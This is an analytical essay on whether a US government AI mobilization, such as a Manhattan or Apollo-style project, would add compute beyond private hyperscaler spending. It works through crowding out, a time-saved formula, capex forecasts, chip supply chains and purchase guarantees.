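# Would state mobilization add AI resources beyond what private capital already supplies?

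## What would a government have to add for AI to arrive sooner?

Private companies build today's most capable AI systems. Training one takes a very large number of specialized chips working together, the electricity to run them, and skilled researchers. The companies pay for all of this with revenue and investors' money. State mobilization would change who directs those resources. It means any use of government money, orders or legal powers to direct a large share of national resources to AI development. Its strongest form is nationalization, where the state takes over the companies or their assets. People who discuss the idea usually have two American precedents in mind: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which put astronauts on the Moon.

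Several forecasters expect the United States to mobilize state resources for AI, and some of them expect advanced AI to arrive sooner as a result. That would happen only if the government supplied something companies would otherwise lack, or put the resources they already have to use faster. Even enormous government spending on chips could leave the date almost unchanged if companies would have bought the same chips anyway.

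### Who expects a speedup, and from what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI-lab researcher, describes the most sweeping mobilization in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into one national effort. He also expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He wants the effort to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that most AI runs on) and to put the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions more. Most of his argument, though, is about keeping the technology from Chinese spies and giving it a chain of command that doesn't end with a startup's chief executive. He doesn't estimate in the chapter how many months the project would save.

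*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional leading AI company. In the story, the government mostly contributes other companies' computers. Officials draw up a plan to give the leading company its rivals' data centers, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over defense-related industry. In the story's slowdown ending, the president carries out a version of this plan.

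The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-style program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation in November 2024. AGI means AI that at least matches people across every kind of mental work. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, starts from that recommendation. It estimates that the computing power for the largest training run would be available about two years ahead of schedule, with roughly one of those years coming from consolidation alone.

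In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) take the scenario seriously without assuming that the extra resources would be available. They describe a "US National Project" based on accounts by Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They list hardware limits among the difficulties the project would face, and they think it could prove unacceptably dangerous.

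### A baseline that grows

The right comparison for any of these plans is the AI resources that companies and investors would supply anyway, including what they would add while the government was getting organized.

AI spending is growing so fast that comparing a proposed government program with spending at the time of the proposal can mislead. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, estimated that a Manhattan-scale sprint toward AGI would cost some $80 billion a year, based on the original project's peak share of US GDP, about 0.4%. They called this sum effectively beyond the means of the private sector, which was a sensible judgment at the time. Six years later, worldwide capital expenditure on AI (capex, the spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers) is approaching $1 trillion a year, about twelve times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't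 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Berg and Ho similarly found that a project funded at Apollo's peak share of GDP would have a budget in line with what Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, was already on course to earn from American customers.

Compute, or computing power, grows even faster than the spending because each generation of chips provides more of it per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. A government program that added as much compute as OpenAI has today would double OpenAI's total if it delivered immediately. If the program took two years and OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling each year, OpenAI would by then have sixteen times its present compute, and the program would add about 6%.

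The baseline is a forecast and could be too high or too low. Epoch AI warns that rapid capex growth is not guaranteed after 2026. If investors lost confidence and private spending stopped growing, a government that kept buying would add a great deal.

### Four effects, one of them negative

A government that enters this market can change the compute available to an AI project in four ways.

State mobilization can create new supply, such as chips that a factory would not otherwise have made or a power plant that nobody would have built. It can reallocate existing resources from one user to another without increasing the total. It can also make better use of what exists, for instance by running machines during hours when they would stand idle. Finally, it can displace private activity, which economists call crowding out, when companies cut their own spending in response or lose purchases to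 the state. The net addition is the sum of the first three effects minus the fourth.

Government support can add less compute than it appears to if private backers cut their own spending in response. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading project is on course to have 100 units of compute next year. The government pays for production that yields 5 more, transfers 30 from other companies, and gains the equivalent of 5 through better scheduling. These additions total 40 units, but the project's private backers then cancel 20 units they had meant to buy, so the project ends up with 120 rather than 140.

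That sum is for one project, which is the right unit if the date of advanced AI depends on the leading project. The 30 transferred units add nothing to the country's total, because someone else in the country already had them. Additionality is the part of a government's contribution that would not have existed otherwise. Moving a chip from one data center to another can help the project that receives it, but it has no additionality for the national stock of chips. Buying company shares may do even less. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* relayed reports that senior US officials had discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies. If the state buys shares from existing holders, ownership changes but nobody gets another chip. If the company issues new shares, it gets cash, which helps only if it was short of cash.

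Government purchases of chips can crowd out private buyers even if no one voluntarily cancels an order. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of Congress in May that the federal government had too little compute of its own to run the best models, and cited a newspaper report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up. OpenAI has an interest in the matter because it supplies models to the government. Even if the need is real, the agencies would have to compete with other buyers for chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPU rental prices have risen by around 30% this year, which suggests that supply is already limited. Unless manufacturers respond to the new orders by making more chips, other buyers will get fewer. The agencies would also use their chips to run finished models, so the purchase could leave slightly less compute for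 developing new ones.

### From compute to time

Turning a net addition into months takes one line of arithmetic. Let the baseline grow by a factor g each year. If mobilization multiplies compute once by a factor m, and growth then carries on at its old rate, any given level of compute beyond that point arrives sooner by

time saved, in years = ln(m) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. To see why, start from a stock C. After t years the baseline reaches C × g^t and the mobilized path reaches m × C × g^t. The baseline will get to that same level too, after some further time s, and during that time it has to grow by exactly the factor m. So g^s = m, and taking logarithms gives s = ln(m) / ln(g). The starting stock and the target have both dropped out, which means the saving is the same for a modest goal and for a distant one.

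If compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), roughly OpenAI's recent pace, 10% more compute saves about 25 days. A doubling saves six months. A fourfold increase saves a year, which is about what Berg and Ho expect from consolidation. The table also shows the growth rate of the world's total compute stock, about threefold a year, and a hypothetical slowdown to twofold.

| Compute multiplied by | Baseline grows 4× a year | Baseline grows 3× a year | Baseline grows 2× a year |
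|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25 days | 32 days | 50 days |
| 2 | 6 months | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 15 months | 24 months |

The faster private compute grows, the less time government help saves, because the companies would soon have reached the same level by themselves. In the invented example above, the advertised 40% boost would save 89 days at g = 4, while the true gain of 20% would save 48. If a government displaces more compute than it adds, m falls below one and the project is delayed. A project left with 10% less compute reaches each level about four weeks late.

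The formula assumes a proportional and lasting boost, but the boost from a one-time purchase is neither. The program that delivers one OpenAI's worth of compute after two years raises the total from 16 units to 17, so m is about 1.06. That saves 16 days, rather than the six months that seemed likely when the program was announced. To keep the original advantage, the government would have to buy four times as much each year as it did the year before.

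A government could instead raise the growth rate itself, and then the time saved does depend on the target. If the goal is sixteen times today's compute, fourfold annual growth reaches it in two years. Fivefold growth reaches it in 1.72 years, a little over three months sooner, and the gain would be larger for a more distant goal. But gaining those three months takes a lot of extra compute. When the faster path reaches the goal, it has 47% more compute than the baseline has at that moment, and the government would have to find the difference.

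### A date for compute is not a date for AI

The dates above are for when a given amount of compute would be available. Whether a capability arrives on the same schedule depends on how much of the remaining work more compute can speed up.

Levin and Maas borrow the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. When the surface area is small, each idea depends on the one before it, so extra resources mostly sit idle. They argue that the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what the sub-problems were. By 1942 physicists did know, and more money could speed up the work. Writing in 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI research had most likely not yet reached that stage. The enormous investments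 since then suggest that many investors now disagree, though they can profit from useful products without a roadmap to AGI.

Even in a well-mapped program, some steps must be done in sequence, an objection Berg and Ho raise to their own estimate. A developer who wants to make a training run a thousand times larger normally works up to it through scaling experiments and trial runs meant to catch failures before they become disastrous. This takes time no matter how many chips are available. Berg and Ho suggest that this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort to train than expected.

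Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to better methods and the other half to more compute. If extra compute did not speed up the improvement in methods, doubling compute at g = 4 would bring a given capability forward by only three months, because it would accelerate only half of the progress. That is probably too pessimistic, since researchers need compute to test new methods. In *AI 2027*, a shortage of compute for experiments limits the leading company's research. The six months in the table could therefore shrink or stay the same, depending on how much a lack of compute was slowing research.

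### When money is not what is missing

A data center needs chips, power, cooling, a building and staff in fairly fixed proportions. If a site has electricity for only 50,000 chips, a grant to buy 10,000 more won't add computing capacity, because the site can't power them. Electricity is the binding constraint in this case, meaning that more of any other input doesn't help. Once the site has enough power, another input becomes the binding constraint.

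More money directly helps AI arrive sooner only when money is the scarce input. It plausibly was in 2020. Levin and Maas noted that no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, so $80 billion from a state would have changed what the field could attempt.

The large American developers now describe a different shortage, that of compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in June 2026 that there "just is not going to be enough compute in the world" to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Executives like to talk up demand for their products, so the remark alone is weak evidence. The rise in GPU rental prices is better evidence, and it fits what he said. The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, modeled an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center and found that a one-year delay costs it more than $500 million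 over its life. Its owner should therefore be willing to pay at least double the usual price of power to open a year sooner. A government subsidy is of limited use to such a buyer, who would already pay extra and needs somebody who can deliver the electricity.

Money may become the bottleneck again. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), already spend most of their operating profits on capital expenditure (capex). Epoch AI calculates that once the top AI developers have absorbed most of the world's existing AI compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require capex to more than double annually. Private investors might refuse to fund that increase, while a government might agree to if factories and power plants could keep up with the orders.

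## How much are private companies already spending on AI?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gets that total by adding up the companies' quarterly results, and calculates that it equals 84% of what the four spent in all of 2024. The Financial Times counted $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Almost all of the difference is in Amazon's figure. Fitzgerald includes its finance leases, long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases, and gets $78.7 billion, while the newspaper has $75.8 billion.

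A narrower measure counts only cash paid for property and equipment. By that measure, the four companies spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of the year, up 93% from $257.4 billion a year earlier, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Spending also almost doubled by the broader measure.

The companies also tell investors what they expect to spend over the full year. Fitzgerald's tally shows how those plans have moved since January.

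| Company | 2026 capex planned in January | 2026 capex planned in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The increase alone comes to some $80–100 billion in nine months. That is roughly ten times the reported $9 billion for spy agencies' computing.

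Only Microsoft has lowered its spending plan since July, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers of computing capacity delivered late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts the company still had more demand than it could supply. The cut therefore seems to reflect the late deliveries rather than a lack of money or less willingness to spend.

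### Forecasts for 2027

Published spending forecasts for next year range from about $1 trillion to $1.66 trillion. Much of that difference arises because forecasters count different companies, so the figures are closer than they look. Adding them together would double-count spending, since nearly all of them include the same four companies.

Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for his four companies. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, also counts Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Goldman Sachs strategists forecast $1.2 trillion for the five largest American hyperscalers, $100 billion above the Wall Street consensus, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026).

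The market researcher TrendForce gets a larger total partly because it includes four Chinese companies: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). The bank UBS tries to estimate all AI capex, whoever pays for it, and Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* gives its figures. Morgan Stanley's estimate, which covers large cloud companies and specialist data-center operators, is the highest (*2 Konzerne zahlen über 40 Prozent*, 2026).

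| Forecaster | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta | $720–740 billion (the companies' own plans) | about $1 trillion |
| Moody's | Those four, Oracle and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | possibly over $1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs strategists | Five largest US hyperscalers | not given | $1.2 trillion |
| UBS | All AI capex | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
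| TrendForce | Five US and four Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | Large cloud companies and specialist operators | not given | about $1.66 trillion |

Several of these totals omit SpaceX, whose spending is becoming too large to leave out. Finance.ua reports that the company, which went public in June, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, the latter for its Colossus data centers in Tennessee. Both figures are plans, and the second would triple the company's spending in a year, so they warrant some skepticism.

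All of these forecasters expect spending to rise, but the two that forecast multiple years expect growth to slow. TrendForce expects capex to grow 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027. UBS expects growth of 40% in 2027 and 7% in 2028, when it puts the total at $1.5 trillion. If UBS is right, a government program that started in 2028 would face a much larger private baseline than today's, but that baseline would be growing much more slowly.

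Investors are more nervous than the forecasters. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta already spend more than their businesses bring in, so reaching the 2027 figures depends partly on lenders. But much of the future spending is already under contract. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, for equipment, capacity and energy over several years.

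### What the totals include and what they miss

Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or about 65%. The other $27.6 billion went to the rest of the company, including its shopping and delivery business. AWS also hosts ordinary websites and databases. Alphabet's spending comes closer to being entirely for AI, since the company describes the vast majority of its capex as technical infrastructure to support AI.

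Even totals labeled "AI" can include ordinary business spending. UBS attributes 80% of its AI capex to the four companies plus SpaceX, which would be $800 billion of its $1 trillion total for 2026. Those five companies plan to spend about $818 billion on everything they build, including warehouses, so UBS seems to be counting nearly all of their capex as AI.

Only part of this money goes to frontier AI, meaning the development of the most capable models. Companies also use the same data centers to answer chatbot queries, rank advertisements and serve corporate customers, and frontier labs use only part of the world's AI compute. These totals mostly don't list the labs' own bills separately. When OpenAI or Anthropic rents computers from a cloud company, the cloud company's capex already includes the machines, so adding the rent would count them twice.

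Company capex totals are worldwide, so they include the full cost of a data center that Microsoft builds in Europe and don't measure what the United States has. Much of what goes into American sites is also imported. The economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment made a more modest net contribution to GDP because so much of it bought imported goods.

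Some construction is missing from the totals. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Other investors are funding the remaining 80%, so most of the construction spending appears outside Meta's accounts. Meta will start paying rent on the projects in 2028 and 2029. According to Moody's, the five big American hyperscalers have signed about $1 trillion in data-center leases that have not yet begun.

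### Chips against buildings and power

About two thirds to three quarters of the money goes to hardware. Alphabet told investors that 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centers. Microsoft put about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived assets, mainly processors such as Nvidia's GPUs, up from 50% a year earlier, according to udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. The two companies categorize their spending differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

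If the four companies spend two thirds of $730 billion (the middle of their planned range) on hardware, that is nearly $490 billion this year. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because part of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 suggests a similar share. It expects AI server sales to approach $920 billion, about 60% of the capex it forecasts for its nine companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). This is also a rough guide, because other customers buy AI servers.

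A public program that copied the private mix would have to spend two or three dollars on hardware for every dollar on sites. It would also have to keep spending, because most of what a one-time grant buys would wear out within a decade. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centers seven to 40.

Rising prices account for part of the growth in these budgets. TrendForce attributes the increase in AI-server sales to both larger shipments and costlier components, and Hood told analysts that higher memory and storage costs would push up Microsoft's capex in the first half of 2027. If prices rise, 60% more spending buys less than 60% more of the same equipment. New chips do more computing per dollar, which at least partly offsets the higher prices.

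### Manhattan and Apollo

The two precedents for a national AI project, Apollo and the Manhattan Project, are smaller than the AI industry such a project would join. Berg and Ho put peak-year spending at 0.8% of US GDP for Apollo and 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, which they converted in mid-2025 to about $244 billion and $122 billion.

The economy has grown since then. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives growth in current-dollar GDP as 6.2% at an annual rate. Second-quarter GDP was $32.56 trillion according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, which reproduces the official series. One quarter of growth at that annual rate brings it to

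$32.56 trillion × 1.062^(1/4) ≈ $33.06 trillion.

In an economy of that size, the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost $132 billion and Apollo's would cost $264 billion. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion, or about 2.2% of GDP, which is more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share and nearly three times Apollo's. At their third-quarter pace, equal to 2.5% of GDP, they spend as much as the Manhattan Project's peak year in less than two months and as much as Apollo's in less than four.

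The four had already passed both marks in 2024. Fitzgerald's comparison implies that they spent about $250 billion that year, or 0.85% of US GDP, which was $29.3 trillion according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service.

Some of this year's capex goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but not enough to bring the AI part below Apollo's share or the Manhattan Project's. Non-AI spending would have to exceed 64% of the total for the AI part to fall below Apollo's share, and 82% for it to fall below the Manhattan Project's. The comparison also favors the government projects, because their figures cover whole programs, while capex excludes salaries and electricity bills.

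The percentages can mislead in two ways. First, four competing companies duplicate each other's work and sell services to millions of customers, whereas the Manhattan Project had one customer and one goal. Second, spending equal to 2.2% of GDP doesn't mean that AI data centers make up 2.2% of American output, because GDP subtracts imports. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* reports that Goldman Sachs expects annualized spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, or nearly 4% of the US economy, but the bank also notes that most information processing equipment comes from abroad. Much of a public budget for AI hardware would also go abroad.

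### What a public budget would add

The four companies plan to spend $730 billion this year, so each $1 billion of public money would add 0.14%. The $9 billion reported for the spy agencies would add 1.2% if all of it went to computing capacity.

Much federal AI spending doesn't directly add computing capacity. Research budgets pay for salaries and university grants as well as machines, and an agency that subscribes to a chatbot helps the seller afford more chips but doesn't install any itself. The closest thing to a public build-out is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific research by joining AI to the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. To add even 1% to the four companies' capex, it would have to buy $7.3 billion of computing capacity in a year. A publicly owned supercomputer costing $1 billion would be a major purchase for a laboratory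 but would add only 0.14%. If a company pays for a machine and installs it at a government laboratory, its cost should be counted in the private total.

Congress would have to appropriate far more to add substantially to total AI spending. The table shows how much it would have to provide in a single year, assuming private buyers don't cut back.

| Increase over private capex | Four companies, 2026 ($730 billion) | Four companies, 2027 (Fitzgerald's $1 trillion) | All AI capex, 2027 (UBS's $1.4 trillion) |
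|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $73 billion | $100 billion | $140 billion |
| 50% | $365 billion | $500 billion | $700 billion |
| 100% | $730 billion | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

Adding 10% to private AI spending this year would cost the government about 0.2% of GDP, half the share that the Manhattan Project took. Adding 50% would cost 1.1% of GDP, a larger share than Apollo took at its peak. Adding 10% next year instead would cost about $27 billion more than adding it this year.

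A program with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would add 18% to the four companies' capex this year, and one with Apollo's share would add 36%. The world's stock of AI compute has recently been tripling every year. If that growth continued, the programs raised compute by the same percentages as capex, and public spending then kept pace with private spending, the world would reach any given level of compute about 55 days sooner with the Manhattan-sized program and about 103 days sooner with the Apollo-sized one. Both figures are too high, because an 18% increase in a year's purchases raises the total stock by less than 18%. A government could increase one lab's compute by a much larger percentage by giving it the whole sum.

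These percentages also depend on the assumption that an extra dollar buys as much computing capacity as each dollar already being spent. Microsoft's late deliveries are a reason to doubt that.

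## Could public money buy more chips than the industry already makes?

Public money would add very few chips in the first year, because the companies that make AI chips already sell everything they can produce. New plants that a government paid for now would open in 2028 at the earliest. Until then, the government would mostly outbid companies for chips that would be made anyway. Over several years, public money could add more, since suppliers expand when they get higher prices and firm orders.

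### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

AI chips are made on silicon wafers. A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print layers of circuitry on each wafer, and the finest layers need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of these machines. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for $4.59 billion, or about $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

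In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would raise annual capacity to about 85 and then 110. In October its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that even this would not fully meet demand. Customers are placing orders for 2028, and some have asked about 2030.

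A government could easily afford all 110 machines ASML plans to make in 2028. At current prices, they would cost about $30 billion, less than a quarter of the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, scaled to today's GDP. But ASML would still make only 110, and chipmakers would have to do without the machines they were counting on. Making machines faster would raise output less than making more of them, but sooner. A model due in early 2027 will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and ASML sells upgrades that speed up machines its customers already own.

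The next step is making the wafers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel make the rest, according to Mint's *'No more wafers'*. At a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." In June, he had seriously acknowledged that demand exceeded what the company could supply, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*.

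TSMC is expanding quickly. It has nearly 20 plants in progress, and it expects its annual capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its newest generation, to more than double in 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, which includes a transcript of the company's October call with investors. For the previous generation, 3-nanometer, Wei gave four opening dates:

| New 3-nanometer plant | Start of volume production |
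|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further plant | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | 2028 |

TSMC announced the further plant in Tainan in October 2026 and should start production there about 15 to 20 months later. That is probably close to the fastest a new fab can open, since TSMC is building in its home country and already knows how to run the process. Elon Musk's Terafab, a chip factory project he is developing with Tesla and SpaceX, has no such experience. Musk is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2028 but acknowledges considerable uncertainty about the date, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

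TSMC can also make more AI chips in its existing plants. It is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production, and it could in principle move capacity away from smartphone chips, which bring in 21% of its revenue. That move would add to the world's AI compute without increasing the total number of wafers.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked, connected memory chips that deliver data to the processor quickly. Three companies make it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, puts SK Hynix's market share at about 60%, with Samsung and Micron catching up. Memory of all kinds seems to be very scarce. Samsung, which also makes many other products, forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would rise more than 780%, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*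 (2026). Memory makers are expanding, but like TSMC they need ASML's lithography machines, and they accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter. A government that financed a new memory plant would therefore be competing with TSMC for those machines.

The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this for AI chips with a technique called CoWoS. Wei said in October that CoWoS was still in short supply although the company adds a lot of capacity every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). Packaging can grow faster than wafer production. Dean cites reports that TSMC's packaging capacity rose 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024. But TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so chips made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan before anyone can use them, though the company plans at least two packaging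 plants in Arizona.

A government would have trouble knowing which of these steps to pay for. In April 2025, Dean expected packaging and memory to limit AI chip production for three years and thought wafers "very unlikely" to do so. His forecast was reasonable, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's advanced production lines in 2023 and some of those lines were partly idle. A year and a half later, Wei was turning customers away for lack of wafers. Packaging was still short, as Dean had expected, but a public program that followed his forecast and paid only for packaging and memory would now have to wait for wafers.

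### What 25% more money would buy

Adding 25% to what everyone already spends on AI chips would take a government about $120 billion a year, based on the nearly $490 billion the four big companies are spending on hardware this year. As a share of GDP, that is not far below the Manhattan Project's peak.

The result depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent. Call it e. If the price goes up by a factor p, output goes up by a factor p^e. Total spending is price times output, and it has gone up by a factor of 1.25, so

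p × p^e = 1.25

which gives

p = 1.25^(1/(1 + e)) and output = 1.25^(e/(1 + e)).

If the elasticity of supply is 0.5 and private buyers keep spending the same number of dollars, the price rises by 16% and output by about 8%. For every 100 chips the industry made before, it now makes about 108. The government buys about 22 of them, and private buyers get about 86, which is 14 fewer than before. Nearly two thirds of the government's chips therefore come from other buyers, and the rest come from added production.

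An 8% gain saves little time. If the world's stock of AI compute triples every year and the government keeps adding 25% to spending, the stock eventually becomes about 8% larger than it would have been, so it reaches any given level 25 days sooner. A program that lasted only one year would save about 17 days, because a third of the stock at the end of that year would predate the program.

The table repeats the calculation for two other elasticities. Its fifth column shows what the government pays for each chip that would not otherwise exist, as a multiple of the old price.

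| Supply elasticity | Price | Output | Government gets / private buyers lose, per 100 chips | Public cost per additional chip | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +22% | +2% | 20 / 18 | 12 times the old price | 7 days |
| 0.5 | +16% | +8% | 22 / 14 | 3.2 times | 25 days |
| 2 | +8% | +16% | 23 / 7 | 1.6 times | 49 days |

Even if suppliers could expand without limit at the old price, the whole 25% would save only 74 days.

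The assumption about private budgets matters a lot. Companies might respond to higher prices by spending more, and Microsoft already expects to do so for memory. In the extreme case, they would pay whatever it took to keep all 100 of their chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price would rise by 39% and output by 18%, which would save about 55 days. But private buyers' hardware bills would also rise by 39%, or about $190 billion a year for the four big companies. Three of the four already spend more than their income, so they could probably cover only part of the increase.

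The true elasticity isn't known, but over a few months it appears to be close to zero. Epoch AI reported in May that GPU rental prices had risen roughly 30%, even though rents on existing chips normally fall as better ones come out. It suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic caused most of the squeeze by buying compute aggressively. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data center belonging to its rival xAI, and part of a second one. The deal may have included a large premium, but it only moved existing chips from one lab to another.

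Rents are an imperfect guide, though, because they show what people will pay to use existing chips, while the elasticity in the table concerns the production of new ones. Over a longer period, production has responded strongly to demand. The big cloud companies raised their capital expenditure by about 70% in 2025, and the amount of new compute installed that year was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. ASML expects to make about 65 standard EUV machines this year, up from 44 last year. These figures alone don't establish a high elasticity, because chips were also getting better and suppliers had planned for much of the growth years in advance. The elasticity measures how much more suppliers would make in response to money they had not expected.

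ASML's plans between July and October come closer to a test of that. Orders kept growing faster than ASML had expected. It kept its 2027 growth target at 30% but began looking for ways to exceed the 30% planned for 2028. If other suppliers are similar, the first row of the table is about right for chips that a government wants within a year, and the middle row seems a reasonable guess for two years out. An elasticity of 2 would probably take several years of sustained orders that suppliers trusted, and every step in the supply chain would have to expand together. If fabs can make only 5% more wafers, doubling the number of packaging plants will produce at most 5% more chips.

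The calculation also assumes that chips go to whoever pays most, which may not be true. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes Wei as saying that TSMC does "not pick-and-choose or play favorites" among customers while capacity is tight. If TSMC does ration its wafers, a government with more money might not get even the 20 or so chips per 100 shown in the table, unless it also used legal powers to move up the queue.

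### A guaranteed buyer

A government could help more by protecting suppliers against a collapse in demand after they build new plants than by bidding for chips.

TSMC has plenty of money to build with. In the third quarter its operations generated about NT$920 billion in cash, and it spent NT$443 billion on capital expenditure. It ended the quarter with about $126 billion in cash and securities. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

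TSMC doesn't build even faster partly because equipment is scarce, as its finance chief acknowledged on the October call, and partly, it seems, because it is cautious. The company has sent teams to American data centers to check that construction is on schedule and that there will be enough electricity, presumably because it doesn't want to make chips that customers can't use. Wei also said TSMC was planning prudently for 2027 because rising component prices were hurting consumer markets.

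This caution makes sense for TSMC. A fab it orders today will open in 2028, when UBS expects growth in AI capital expenditure to fall to 7%. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP that a slowdown in spending by the biggest buyers would quickly affect chipmakers. An empty fab could cost TSMC billions of dollars. If TSMC builds too little, it loses some sales, but the shortage also helps it keep a gross margin of 66%. Much of the harm from underbuilding falls on AI developers who go without chips, and TSMC has no reason to consider all of that harm when it decides how much to build.

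A purchase guarantee could change that decision. The government would promise to buy, at an agreed price, whatever additional plants couldn't sell to private customers. If the boom continued, companies would buy all of the chips and the guarantee would cost nothing. It also wouldn't take chips away from private buyers. If it led suppliers to produce 10% more, the world would reach a given level of compute 32 days sooner at threefold annual growth, or 50 days sooner if growth had slowed to twofold, which is a better return than spending $120 billion a year on chips.

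TrendForce expects AI server sales of about $920 billion in 2027, so if the boom ended, a guarantee covering an extra 10% could oblige the government to buy up to $92 billion of servers that hardly anyone else wanted. Suppliers would have to believe that Congress would honor the guarantee several years and perhaps two elections later.

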